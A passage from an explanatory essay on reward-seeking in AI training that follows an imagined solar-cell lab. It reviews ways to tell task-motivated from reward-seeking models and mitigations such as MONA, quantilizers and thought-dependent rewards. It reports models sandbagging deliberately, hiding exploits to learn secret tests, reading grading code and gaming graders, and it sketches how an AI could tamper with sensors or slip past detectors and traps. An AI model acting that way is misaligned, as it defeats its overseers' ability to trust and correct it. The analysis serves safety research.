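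A model may also side with the grader because it treats the grader's criteria as what its developer really wants. Some versions of gpt-oss-120b reasoned about a hierarchy of instructions and ranked OpenAI's grader high in it because the grader belonged to OpenAI. Such a model is still sensitive to the grader, but the cause is a mistake about who is in charge, which a clear explanation might correct.

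A small gap on a new model could mean that the model doesn't care about its grader or that it didn't think of the documents. The researchers had to adjust their recipe many times before it worked reliably, and in some settings the models rarely brought up what they had learned. In the task with the promise, for example, Kimi K2.5 almost never mentioned the invented preferences about error handling and didn't change its style. The tasks were also mostly short, so the results may not carry over to an AI that runs a laboratory for months.

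Models might also realize the documents are fake. The researchers searched about 80,000 answers for signs of doubt and found only one, in which a model wondered whether the information was a "red herring". But a model could have doubts without writing them down. In a discussion of the study, Højmark and colleagues said that training on fake documents might not work on more capable models, which will have a more coherent picture of the world. They also think developers could already train models to notice implanted falsehoods. If developers began using this test to decide which models to keep, they might accidentally train models to notice the falsehoods.

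### What a model writes about its reasons

Reading a model's written reasoning is the easiest test, and sometimes it is enough. Claude Mythos Preview once obtained the correct answers to a task without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution and wrote that a perfect score would look suspicious. This is hard to read as interest in the task. The absence of such remarks is much weaker evidence. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the two o3 checkpoints wrote about satisfying a grader in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts, but another model that reviewed the transcripts judged that they acted to satisfy a grader in 39 to 42 percent. The reviewing model makes mistakes, but if it is roughly right, the checkpoints sometimes acted to satisfy a grader without writing about it.

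Writing about graders doesn't show that a model is trying to please them, either. OpenAI uses the word *metagaming* for reasoning about grading or oversight that isn't part of the task's scenario, and reports that it increased during o3's capabilities training, in games as well as in tests of capability and alignment. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a sceptical rereading of the published transcripts, includes the researchers' statement that metagaming is not harmful in itself and the observation that successful reward hacking stayed very rare over the same stretch of training.

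Long reasoning can make the motive harder to find. *Metagaming matters for training evaluation and oversight* describes a model that reasons back and forth until it finds some reading on which the misaligned act is what its developers wanted. Suppose the solar-cell AI recalibrates the sensor after writing that the engineers would surely want it to. It could have written the same sentence whether it misunderstood them or wanted the score and looked for a justification. On most of the tasks, o3 remarked openly about pleasing graders about as often at the late checkpoint as at the early one, so someone who relied on those remarks would have missed the trend that the fine-tuned copies revealed.

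### Looking for the grading code

A model's actions can be better evidence than its writing, especially if it looks for the program that scores it. In the tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the o3 checkpoints searched for or read grading code in about a quarter to a third of attempts where they could run commands, and the late checkpoint did so more often. Højmark and colleagues also cite a METR evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, in which the model hid exploits in its interim submissions to extract information about a secret set of tests.

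The METR case is stronger evidence than the searches. A programmer who joins a project reads its tests to find out what the code should do, and a task-motivated AI could open a grading file for the same reason. The o3 figures also include cases where the model came across the file while exploring. The AI's behavior after reading the file is more informative. If the solar-cell AI learns from the simulator's code that very thin layers produce false scores, it will avoid such layers or report the error if it is after the task, and use them if it is after the reward.

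A model can also search out of habit after searching has stopped being useful. When the researchers asked the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b a simple question about what it had read, it gave no usable answer in 23 of 96 attempts and instead tried to search a code repository or the web, although it had neither. Searching could not earn it a score, so the behavior fits a learned routine better than a plan to get reward.

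### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also examine a model's *activations*, the internal numbers it computes as it works. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to recognise a topic, such as grading, from these numbers. With *steering*, researchers add or subtract a pattern of activations to strengthen or weaken the topic, and check whether the behaviour changes. Probes can detect thoughts that the model never writes down, as in the system cards for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. But Højmark and colleagues point out that these results show awareness of graders and do not measure reward-seeking directly.

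A reader of Højmark and colleagues quotes passages from the Fable 5 card in which Anthropic judges that the model mostly just believed, passively, that someone would grade its work. In some cases, the evidence suggested that it was deliberately acting to satisfy the grader. When Anthropic steered the model away from thinking about graders, its behaviour changed mainly in superficial ways, such as style and presentation, and serious misbehaviour didn't noticeably increase.

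This is mildly reassuring, since it suggests that thinking about the grader was not what kept the model from behaving badly. If the company suppressed the same idea in its AI and got less tidy reports about equally good solar cells, the engineers could reasonably conclude that the AI's interest in the score mostly affected the reports. But steering may weaken only one of several ways a model represents its grader. Anthropic also changed some of the same habits by making the training tasks look more like ordinary use, which reduced awareness of the grader modestly at most, so that awareness can't be the whole explanation.

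### Offers, and work that nobody scores

Engineers can also look for cases in which doing the task and getting the reward require different actions. Turner's choice between reward without the task and the task without reward is the clearest example, and o3's even number was a small version of it. How much such a choice shows depends on whether the AI believes the options are as described. Suppose a task-motivated AI would choose the working cell 95 percent of the time, and a reward-seeking one would do so 10 percent of the time. Seeing an AI choose the working cell once would then multiply the odds that it is task-motivated by 9.5.

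Now suppose that the reward-seeking AI recognises the offer as a test 80 percent of the time, and always picks the working cell when it does because it expects a hidden grader to approve. Overall, it picks the working cell 82 percent of the time (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1). A good choice then multiplies the odds that the AI is task-motivated by only 0.95/0.82, or about 1.16. A bad choice still multiplies the odds that it is reward-seeking by 3.6, because the reward-seeking AI makes that choice 18 percent of the time and the task-motivated one 5 percent. Tests of this kind are therefore better at exposing reward-seeking than at ruling it out.

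Another approach is to let the AI work where there is no grader. A task-motivated system should still design a good cell, while an AI that wants only a high score has no reason to. But this test works only if the AI is certain that no one is scoring its work. If it gives a probability *p* that someone is, the expected score of a design is *p* times the score it would get if graded. Lowering *p* from 1 to 0.01 makes every expected score smaller but doesn't change how the designs rank, so an AI that cares only about its score will keep designing for the grader as long as *p* is above zero.

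This changes if pleasing the grader takes effort. If it would raise the score by 0.3 but take effort equivalent to 0.01 of score, it is worthwhile only when *p*, the chance that the AI is being scored, is above about 3 percent. To remove the incentive, the engineers would have to make the AI more than 96 percent sure that nobody is scoring it, which is difficult with a model trained entirely on scored tasks. Invented documents might also help, if the model believed them.

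An AI that does good work without a grader may still be seeking reward instrumentally. If it wants solar cells and pursues scores only to get them built, it will design a good cell whether or not anyone scores it. A task-motivated AI that ignores scores would behave the same way, except when a good score would help get the cell built. The two can share the same final goal, so to tell them apart, the engineers have to vary what the score leads to as well as whether there is one.

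### Tests for the solar-cell AI

The table assumes that the AI understands each situation and, except where the last column notes otherwise, believes what the engineers want it to believe. "Its aim" is whatever an instrumental reward-seeker hopes to get by scoring well, such as more solar cells or its own survival.

| Test | Task-motivated | Instrumental reward-seeking | Terminal reward-seeking | What could mislead |
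|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary designs on an accurate bench | Submits good cells | Submits good cells | Submits good cells | All three pass, so a pass shows only ability |
| Two copies with opposite beliefs about the colour the bench rewards | Follows the engineers' taste or ignores colour | Follows the bench if scores help its aim | Follows the bench | The AI doubts or forgets the documents, or thinks the bench speaks for the company |
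| Two copies with opposite beliefs about whether scores affect the AI's future | Designs good cells in both | Follows the bench only where scores help its aim | Follows the bench in both | Pleasing the bench has become a habit, or the aim doesn't depend on the AI's future |
| A perfect score for a dead cell, or zero for a working one | Chooses the working cell | Chooses whichever helps its aim | Chooses the perfect score | The AI suspects a test and picks what a hidden grader would like |
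| A run that nobody scores | Designs a good cell | Does what helps its aim, which may be a good cell | Has no reason to prefer a good cell | The AI thinks someone may be scoring, or works well from habit |
| Access to the simulator's code | Avoids or reports the error with thin layers | Uses the error if a false pass helps its aim | Uses the error | Reading the code can be ordinary diligence, and a cautious cheat may wait |
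| Reading its written reasoning | Gives reasons about the cell | Mentions scores as a means, or leaves them out | Mentions scores as the point, or leaves them out | The AI leaves out its motive or argues itself into a better one |
| Suppressing its internal idea of the grader | Designs equally good cells | Stops tailoring designs to the bench | Stops tailoring designs to the bench | Steering misses part of the idea or damages other abilities |

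## Limiting what the system plans about, how far ahead and how hard

Engineers who can't tell what goal their AI is pursuing can still make that goal matter less by limiting how the AI plans. They can restrict which subjects it plans about, how far ahead its training rewards it for planning, or how hard it searches for a better plan. Each limit weakens a different step of the four-step argument, and each makes the AI somewhat less capable.

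### Keeping the AI to one subject

An AI can't plan to influence an engineer if it doesn't know that engineers exist. One proposal applies this to an AI that designs nanotechnology, or molecule-scale machines. Its designers would make it unable to think about itself, its operators or the wider world, and perhaps about anything except small physical structures. This would block the first two steps of the argument, because the planner would be less general and its world model would leave out the reward process.

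At the solar-cell company, such an AI would know about layers, materials and light. It would get a score for each design but have no concept of a test bench or a log, so it could not form a plan about either. It could still submit a layer thinner than an atom, because the simulator's error concerns layers, which the AI knows about.

A milder version would train the AI only on science and engineering, leaving out text about people, politics and AI. The company could not start from an existing language model, because developers have trained those on much of the internet. The AI would know little about managing engineers, but it could still learn from scientific papers how to cheat the bench. A paper on solar cells, for example, may explain how to calibrate the light sensor and how a wrong calibration inflates the measured efficiency.

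The restriction causes the most trouble when something unexpected happens. Suppose good cells start to fail because the lamp is ageing. An AI that doesn't know about the lamp will look for the fault in its designs, and an engineer will have to find the real cause. A sceptic of the nanotechnology proposal objected that a system like this is just a very good hammer. How much that matters depends on the project. If a project has 200 steps and 5 percent of them go wrong for reasons outside the AI's subject, engineers have to intervene ten times. In a research programme with 20,000 steps, of which 30 percent go wrong this way, they have to intervene 6,000 times.

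### Separate services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a talk on how advanced AI might develop, Drexler (2018) suggested a way to get broad ability without building one broadly capable agent. Developers would build many services, each doing a task in bounded time with bounded resources. Together the services could eventually cover everything people do, including developing new services.

His example of a very capable system that is not an agent is a translator. It would need knowledge of history, chemistry and human motives to translate well, but it only turns one string of characters into another. Unlike the nanotechnology proposal, this approach allows knowledge of people and even of the system's own developers. The protection comes from the system not planning beyond its next output.

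Drexler also separates learning from competence. We call a child intelligent because she can learn, and an expert intelligent because he can solve hard problems, which he could still do if he stopped learning. The company could likewise train a design service and switch off its learning before using it. If the service later wrote to the score register by accident, the reward would not change its goals.

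Drexler accepts that many useful services would still be agents, such as a self-driving car, which has to plan and act. He expects people to keep control of the more important decisions by asking for options, since they won't want a system to guess what they want. The company could have one service propose designs and another run the bench, while an engineer chooses which cells to build. The design service would then have no route to the light sensor, which blocks the fourth step as well.

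The company could easily lose this protection. To save the engineer's time, it might add a service that directs the others, and train that service on the final scores. The new service would have a broad task, knowledge of the bench and a way to control the bench, even though each service under it had strict limits.

### Whether hard research stays in one field

A restricted AI may be unable to do the research that people want most. *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, part of If Anyone Builds It's online material for a book on the dangers of advanced AI, says an AI could "possibly" cure Alzheimer's disease without persisting when it gets stuck, deciding what it needs to learn or running its own experiments, because a fairly simple drug might be enough. It says, without certainty, that cancer is more likely to require an AI with a very deep understanding of biology. Ageing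 is the only one of the three for which it seems confident that the AI would have to be dogged and goal-oriented.

The argument behind this is that researchers can describe the result they want but not the steps that lead to it. Nobody can list the obstacles in advance, so the AI can't have memorised a solution to each one. It has to work out solutions as it goes, by looking for whatever leads to the result. An AI that can get past 100 very different obstacles can probably get past another, which might be an engineer who wants to cancel the project.

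The reply is that a system can be persistent within one subject. A chess program overcomes almost every difficulty its opponent creates on the board, but never tries to distract the opponent. An AI could search just as hard for good scientific ideas if its developers selected the ideas for scientific merit, without considering their effect on the world. Drexler adds that research and development is a collection of fairly narrow technical tasks. People could take the initiative and divide up the work, and the AI would only have to complete each task.

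Which side is right seems to depend on where the obstacles come from. Choosing layer thicknesses is like chess, because the simulator contains every difficulty the AI will meet. But when cells fail after ten years on a roof, the cause might be the weather, the glue or the installers, and an AI that can't think about installers won't find the cause if it lies with them. So a narrow AI may not be able to deliver a narrow product. The claim about initiative is strongest for research that nobody knows how to divide up, and a better solar cell may not need that kind of research.

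In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind take a similar view of restricting actions. They note that engineers can keep an AI that manages a data centre within a safe range because they know which actions are risky, but that most real settings offer too many ways to do any given thing for this to work. They therefore propose changing which consequences the AI's training rewards, without restricting its knowledge or actions.

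### Training on approval instead of later results

Their method is *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval*, or MONA. In ordinary reinforcement learning, training credits each action with the rewards that follow it, including those that arrive much later. In MONA, training credits the action at step *i* only with

*r*ᴵ(*i*) + *r*ᴬ(*i*),

where *r*ᴵ is any reward that arrives immediately and *r*ᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The optimisation is myopic, or short-sighted, because it ignores everything after the present step. The approval is not, because the overseer looks ahead.

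Suppose the AI has a cell with an efficiency of 20 percent. On Monday it can either refine the cell or shift the light sensor, and on Tuesday the bench will test the cell. Refining the cell will lead to a score of 22, and shifting the sensor to a score of 40. In ordinary training, Tuesday's score counts towards Monday's action, so the AI learns to shift the sensor.

With MONA, an engineer rates Monday's action on Monday. She gives refining the cell 5 points because she can see how it would help, and shifting the sensor 0 because she sees no reason to do it. If the AI shifts the sensor anyway, Tuesday's score of 40 affects only what it learns about its actions on Tuesday.

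The engineer doesn't have to recognise the shift as tampering, because if she has no idea what it does, she still has no reason to rate it above useful work. Developers usually deal with reward hacking by noticing it and correcting the reward. MONA is meant for cases where this fails because the AI's strategy is too subtle for them to notice.

Farquhar and colleagues prove the point about incentives with the kind of arrow diagram that Everitt and colleagues used for reward tampering. When an ordinary agent acts, it has an incentive to control every later state and reward, whereas a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the present state and the present step's rewards. MONA therefore blocks the third step of the argument for tampering whose reward comes later, because training gives such tampering no weight. The AI may still know how the sensor works and be able to reach it.

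### What happened in the experiments

The researchers built three small environments in which cheating takes more than one step. They trained the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash in the first two. In each, ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions.

| Task | The cheat | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Write tests that are trivial to pass | Learns the cheat | Writes varied tests and better programs |
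| Summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan | Hide the nationality in the summary | Learns the cheat | Decides without the nationality |
| Push one box into a hole while a camera watches | Block the camera, then push in two boxes | Learns the cheat | Pushes in one box |

In the programming task, the model with ordinary training began to write the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. It earned a high reward, more than the MONA model, but did badly on a separate set of good tests, where the MONA model did better. The researchers had told both models to start out as bad programmers to leave room for improvement, which makes the task less like ordinary training.

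In the loan task, a biased standard set the reward. The decision it counted as correct always matched the applicant's nationality, but matched their finances only 70 percent of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that used only the finances could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The model with ordinary training scored higher by describing applicants of some nationalities more negatively, which a monitor looking for mentions of nationality did not catch. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, that model's score fell sharply. The MONA model scored near 0.4 with or without the change.

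The camera task is the most similar to moving the light sensor. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole, and the episode ends when the camera detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can collect the reward twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that, in the data the DeepMind team released, the ordinary agent cheated in 91.5 percent of cases and did the task as intended in 7.7 percent. The MONA agent never cheated and did the task as intended in 99.9 percent of cases.

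The test behind those figures favored MONA, because the researchers calculated the overseer's approval from a policy that already did the task correctly. When they added errors to the approval, the agent needed credit for rewards a few steps ahead to do the task well. Even with large errors, they found a horizon at which it succeeded without cheating, but longer horizons made cheating more likely.

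In a further test, MONA training removed the habit from an agent that began by always blocking the camera. This rules out the possibility that MONA works only by keeping the agent from discovering the cheat.

### What short-sighted training gives up

MONA agents earned less measured reward in these experiments, but most of the lost reward was for cheating. MONA would hurt performance more in tasks where no overseer can recognize the best strategy in advance. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer would probably have rated it badly, so training with MONA would have discouraged it. Similarly, the solar-cell AI might miss an odd coating that helps only after several more changes.

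MONA can still produce an agent that is better than its overseer, because people often recognise a good move that they would not have found themselves. If the overseer correctly estimates how well an expert would do after each possible action, an agent that always takes the action with the best total does at least as well as the expert. In January 2025, before the break-in at Hugging Face, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, because those systems were limited and people could still catch most of their cheating.

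### Cheats that fit into one step

MONA does not prevent tampering that is rewarded immediately. If the AI writes 100 to its score register and training reads the register straight away, the reward arrives within the same step and strengthens the action. In the programming task, the model could also have written a program that just listed the expected answers. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to make each step small enough for the overseer to judge, but for a very capable AI a safe step might be very small.

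The AI also has a reason to influence the overseer's rating. If it tells the engineer that shifting the sensor will make the bench more accurate, she may give the shift 6 points instead of 0. So MONA does not discourage the AI from thinking about the grader, and may even encourage it, since the reward for every action now depends on the approval of someone whose opinion the AI can try to predict.

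The engineer also has to rate the AI's action before seeing its result. If she looks at Tuesday's score before rating what the AI did on Monday, shifting the sensor looks like a great success, and the training becomes ordinary reinforcement learning again. Asking another AI to finish the task and using its result as the rating has a similar problem. When the researchers tried this in the loan task, the model learned to write summaries whose tone led the second AI to use the applicant's nationality.

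MONA removes one reason for long-term tampering that training would otherwise give the AI, but the AI may have others. A language model can already have aims or habits from earlier training, and it can make plans that span many steps. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model with a character of its own might still pursue such plans.

In practice the overseer would often be another model. Heath investigated this in a 2026 follow-up, replacing the calculated approval in the camera task with simple learned classifiers. One estimated the probability that an action was part of the intended behaviour, another estimated the probability that it was part of the cheat, and the approval was the first probability minus the second. In the best run the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 percent of the time.

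This is weak evidence about safety because, as Heath points out, an agent that usually fails has few chances to cheat. The runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and Heath did most of them only once. One classifier also had to learn what the cheat looked like, which gives up MONA's main advantage. It is still unknown whether a learned overseer can make a MONA agent both capable and honest.

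### Goals with a finishing line

Engineers can also limit how hard the AI tries, most obviously by giving it a *bounded goal*, where extra success stops counting at some point. The company might ask for one cell above 25 percent and give no extra credit for reaching 26. But as the Friday deadline example showed, an AI that maximises its chance of reaching such a target still has reason to seek more certainty.

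The engineers could instead tell the AI to *satisfice*, which means accepting any plan whose chance of success is above a threshold. In an earlier example, honest work had a 70 percent chance of passing the test, and tampering had an 85.5 percent chance after allowing for detection. If the threshold is 60 percent, both plans qualify, and the rule doesn't favour the honest one. If it is 80 percent, only tampering qualifies.

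Penalising effort doesn't reliably help either, because cheating may take less work. Suppose each action lowers a plan's value by 0.001, an honest design takes 200 actions and moving the sensor takes 5. The honest plan is then worth 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5, and tampering is worth 0.855 − 0.005 = 0.85. The penalty more than doubles the advantage of tampering, from 0.155 to 0.35.

A satisficing agent might also build a maximising one, since that is an effective way to meet its threshold. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the research institute where Jessica Taylor worked, describes this problem and her proposed alternative, the *quantilizer*.

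### Choosing among good ordinary plans

A quantilizer starts from a collection of ordinary plans, such as those human engineers would come up with, each weighted by how likely the engineers are to choose it. It ranks the plans by expected score, keeps the best fraction *q*, and picks one of those at random, with probability proportional to its weight. With *q* = 0.01, it picks from the best 1 percent. Having the AI draw 100 ordinary plans at random and carry out the best could have a similar effect.

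Let *D*(*a*) be the probability of plan *a* among ordinary plans. Keeping only a fraction *q* of the plans makes each remaining one at most 1/*q* times as likely, so the quantilizer picks *a* with a probability of at most

*D*(*a*) / *q*.

If *c*(*a*) is the harm done by plan *a*, and no plan has negative harm, the expected harm is at most

Σ (*D*(*a*) / *q*) · *c*(*a*) = (1/*q*) × (expected harm of an ordinary plan).

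Suppose one ordinary plan in a million involves tampering, and every such plan gets a top score. An AI that picked the plan with the highest score would always tamper. With *q* = 0.01, a quantilizer would tamper with probability at most 0.000001 / 0.01, or 1 in 10,000.

All four steps of the argument can hold for an AI that uses a quantilizer. The AI may be a general planner that knows about the bench, can reach it and ranks tampering first. The quantilizer only limits how much this ranking affects what the AI does, so it weakens the third step but doesn't remove it.

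*Embedded Agency* compares this to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. The guarantee likewise assumes that ordinary plans rarely do harm, so the agents that attacked Hugging Face would have been a very bad source of them. If the company took its ordinary plans from a model that had learned to cheat, 1 plan in 200 might involve tampering. The bound on the chance of tampering would then be 50 percent at *q* = 0.01. At *q* = 0.005 it would be 100 percent, which is no limit at all.

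### What quantilizers cost

A quantilizer can reliably choose a brilliant design only if ordinary plans include such designs often enough. Let *g* be the share of ordinary plans that lead to an excellent cell and *t* the share that tamper, and suppose that tampering scores higher. To choose only from these two groups, the quantilizer has to keep a fraction *t* + *g*, and it then tampers with probability

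*t* / (*t* + *g*).

If *t* is one in a million and *g* is one in 10,000, this is about 1 percent. If excellent cells are as rare as tampering, it rises to 50 percent. The method works best for improvements that a good engineer might make with some luck, and gives little protection when the company wants something no engineer would think of. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a plan from Google DeepMind, rejects such limits on effort because they restrict all of an agent's planning, not only the harmful part. It is more favourable to shortening the horizon, as MONA does.

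Small risks also add up over many decisions. If an AI makes 10,000 separate choices and each carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of tampering, the chance that it tampers at least once is about 63 percent.

Applying the method to each step instead of the whole plan can remove all the protection. Suppose tampering takes three steps, and an engineer would take each one independently 1 percent of the time. The engineer would take all three only one time in a million. But a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 may take each step with certainty, because 0.01 / 0.01 = 1, and so always tamper. The system should therefore rank complete plans, which is much harder when a project lasts for months.

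Taylor also proved that no other method gets a higher expected score for the same limit on risk. As *when to use quantilization* explains, if a strategy may make no plan more than 1/*q* times as likely as it ordinarily is, it gets the highest expected score by raising the highest-scoring plans to that limit. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the overall guarantee depends on the kind of mistake in the score. It holds if the score omits possible harms and only limited benefits. If the omitted benefits can be unlimited but the omitted harms are limited, either copying people or maximising the score gives a better guarantee. If both can be unlimited, only copying people has any guarantee.

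Carey tested the idea on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. In one, a walking robot earned points for leaning forward, and an agent trained to maximise them fell over. Quantilizers did better than the maximising agent on all three tasks. But only the quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 did substantially better than an agent that imitated people, and only on the robot task. On the other two, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. One of these was a pinball game, the only task to which the theory's guarantee applied. Carey's programs learned from a limited number of human attempts and could only approximate a true quantilizer, which may explain some of the gap.

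Anyone who uses a quantilizer also has to choose *q*. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), which studies agents whose reward signal may be wrong, leaves open the question of when an agent could adjust a similar threshold itself. Suppose the solar-cell engineers will accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of tampering. If one ordinary plan in a million involves tampering, they can set *q* as low as 0.001, but if one in 10,000 does, they can't go below 0.1. To be 95 percent sure that the rate is no higher than one in 10,000, they would have to check about 30,000 ordinary plans and find no tampering. For one in a million, they would have to check about three million.

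## Training the system to want the task and not the reward

Limits on planning leave the AI's goal unchanged, but engineers can also intervene in the training that produces it. They can change when the AI's desires update, what the reward depends on, or what they tell the AI about its training. They can also give the AI the reward it wants, so that it has less reason to cheat.

### When to stop changing what the AI wants

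In Byrnes's model, the editor keeps adjusting the AI's desires to match the reward, including the reward's flaws. The engineers might therefore switch the editor off while the AI still wants good cells. The AI could go on learning facts, because a separate process updates its world model.

*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* presents this as a dilemma, and Byrnes doesn't claim to have solved it. If the updates continue, the AI learns to exploit errors in the reward, but if they stop, it keeps whatever desires it has at that point, which may give it no clear guidance in new situations.

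Stopping early is a standard technique in machine learning. A program that learns to recognise cats picks up broad patterns first and the quirks of particular photographs later, so it often does best on new photographs if training stops after the first stage but before the second. The same technique would work for desires if the system learned what the engineers intended before it learned the flaws in the reward.

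Byrnes doubts that the intention is the simpler of the two. "Don't mislead the engineers" and "don't get caught misleading the engineers" both require the AI to model what the engineers believe. He is fairly sure the AI would learn the second one first, because an engineer shows annoyance only when she notices that she has been misled. In that case the desire is wrong from the first update, so there is no good point at which to stop training.

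This is less clear for the solar cell. If the bench is accurate for the first few months, the AI could come to want good cells before it meets any fault, and stopping then might help. But the engineers couldn't tell from the AI's designs when to stop.

Byrnes thinks more selective limits have a better chance. The engineers could find the AI's concept of a working solar cell, manually assign it a very high value, and let other desires update only as long as none becomes comparably strong. He proposed a plan like this in 2023, called it mediocre, and has since become more pessimistic about it.

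One difficulty is *path dependence*, which arises mainly when the AI itself prevents further updates. What it locks in then depends on what it learned first, and so perhaps on the order of the training tasks or the random numbers that started the run. Byrnes considers this a minor problem compared with *concept extrapolation*. A concept is a loose bundle of associations, and a new invention can fit some of them but not others. Suppose the concept is "good solar cell", and the AI thinks of a film that converts far more sunlight than any existing cell but dissolves within a month, so robots have to keep spraying it onto the roof. An engineer would consult her own sense of what matters, but an AI with a frozen desire has no such sense to consult. It might form a preference almost at random, or replace the old concept with new ones that it doesn't care about.

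A commenter on the essay replied that models like Claude Opus already reason in detail about unfamiliar moral cases, using intuitions learned from text and training. Byrnes answered a similar point by saying that the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it, so such cases are less unfamiliar than they look.

A narrow technical goal makes extrapolation easier, because efficiency has a physical definition that new inventions are unlikely to blur. But a precise goal can still be dangerous. Byrnes knows of no concept that is precise in every possible future, safe for a powerful AI to want single-mindedly, and useful for protecting society against other AIs. The solar-cell company needs a goal that is safe in this sense, even if it doesn't need one that protects society. An AI that wants only efficient cells has a reason to stop the engineers from cancelling the project.

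### Rewards that depend on thoughts

Byrnes calls a reward *behaviorist* if it depends only on things outside the AI's mind, such as its actions and their results. The efficiency score and an engineer's rating of a finished design are both examples. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), he argues that such rewards will eventually teach a capable AI to break rules whenever it can do so unnoticed.

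Suppose honest work earns an average reward of 0.7, while tampering earns 1 if nobody notices and much less if somebody does. Suppose also that the AI can tell in advance which tampering the engineers would miss. If it can tamper undetected 10 percent of the time, and tampers only then, it averages 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 1, or 0.73. If better monitoring cuts those opportunities to 1 percent, it still averages 0.703. The advantage over honest work shrinks but stays positive. Byrnes's argument is weaker on whether the AI would learn to tamper for so small an advantage.

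One response is to set traps by staging opportunities to tamper that look safe, then penalising the AI when it takes one. Byrnes compares the AI to a prisoner who tries to escape several times and is harshly punished each time. He still wants to leave, and would if a riot left the gate open. Similarly, the AI would learn that this particular opportunity was not safe, and get better at recognising those that are. Byrnes still recommends traps as a check on an AI's behaviour.

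Another response is that training should favor "follow the rules" over "follow the rules unless nobody will notice" because it is simpler. But Byrnes points out that game-playing programs easily learn exceptions that predict the reward. For example, a program can learn that touching the ghosts in Pac-Man is bad except when they turn blue.

He thinks people largely escape this logic because some of their rewards depend on what they are thinking. He imagines a being that offers to give his spouse a bubble tea if he lets it destroy a distant planet of happy aliens. He would refuse even though nobody would find out, because the thought of the aliens' suffering is unpleasant in itself.

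The reaction doesn't wear off, even though nothing bad happens to a person who ignores suffering far away. Byrnes hypothesizes that the brain learns to detect thoughts about other people, and that this detector is always working but learns only when a real person is present, which the brain can confirm from inborn cues such as faces and voices. If the detector also learned at other times, and each occasion without a visible person removed a tenth of the remaining reaction, only about 0.5 percent would be left after 50 occasions. So a reward that depends on thoughts can work partly by pausing some updates in some situations, as the selective limits were meant to do.

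To build something similar, the company's engineers would have to find the pattern in the AI's internal state that goes with an intention to mislead them. They would need cases in which they knew the AI's intention, so that they could train a detector on them, and a rule for when the detector should stop learning. The reward could then be

*R* = *s* − λ*m*,

where *s* is the score from the bench, *m* is the detector's estimate, from 0 to 1, that the AI means to mislead, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Take a choice between refining a cell honestly for a score of 22 and moving the light sensor for a score of 40. With λ = 25 and *m* = 0.9, moving the sensor is worth 17.5, so honest work wins even if no engineer ever finds out.

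The formula also shows the main weakness, which is that the AI gets more reward if it can plan the same act in a way the detector doesn't recognise. If it comes to think of moving the sensor as a routine adjustment, and *m* falls to 0.3, the reward rises to 32.5 and tampering becomes worthwhile again. Reinforcement learning would strengthen that way of thinking as it does any other that increases reward. Much the same argument therefore applies to an imperfect detector of thoughts as to an imperfect observer of actions. The human version may be more reliable because the drive and the rest of the mind developed under different pressures, but nobody has shown how to reproduce that in an AI.

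Byrnes says that thought-dependent rewards are necessary if developers use reinforcement learning, but not sufficient. Curiosity, for example, makes matters worse. It depends on the AI's internal state, because it rewards the AI for meeting things it couldn't predict, but it also gives the AI another goal that the engineers didn't ask for. Compassion is not fully reliable either. A commenter on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* objected that for most of history people lived alongside slaves and felt no moral discomfort. On that view, much of what people now feel about strangers comes from culture, so copying the inborn drive would not reproduce it.

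Byrnes argues that these rewards are necessary for a future kind of AI that plans with a learned value function. He extends the argument to language models only if most of their ability comes to depend on reinforcement learning, and he accepts that current models get most of theirs from pretraining.

### What a better grader removes

Most engineers would start by improving the grader, with good reason. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) compares training on an exact reward with training on flawed versions of it. The model had to explain a decision by citing the features that determined it. With the exact reward, its true score on new cases rose from 0.731 to an average of 0.871 over two runs of 150 training steps. One of the flawed graders checked only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision, and the model learned to pad its explanations, for example by citing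 eight features when three were enough. A grader that checked only the final outcome gave the model nothing to learn from in 137 of the 150 steps.

A better grader therefore removes both the reward for known exploits and the errors that pull the AI's desires towards the score. But flaws in a grader are hard to detect. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a paper on training with automatic checkers, argues that rising rewards can hide a growing share of hacks and that the records of the training run can't reveal them. Two companies could have identical AIs, simulators and training, yet the simulator could be right about very thin layers at one company and wrong at the other. Both training runs would produce exactly the same designs, scores and internal changes, so no program that reads only those records could tell which company has the problem. The engineers need information from outside the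 training run, for instance from building some of the cells.

AI assistants could help with that. Paul Christiano has said he is most optimistic about training in which the reward function gets smarter in parallel with the AI. Byrnes grants that capable assistants might keep an AI from drifting far towards deception. But he expects them to miss something, so the AI would still learn to avoid getting caught, and assistants trained the same way could have the same fault.

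Even if the engineers overcame all this and built a grader that was never wrong, it would still judge only the designs, so it would have nothing to penalise in a reward-seeker that predicts its verdicts correctly. Højmark and colleagues add that punishing a reward-seeker when it slips up may only correct its beliefs about what earns reward in that setting. They cite earlier work in which training against misbehaviour carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders.

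### Honest answers, dishonest lessons

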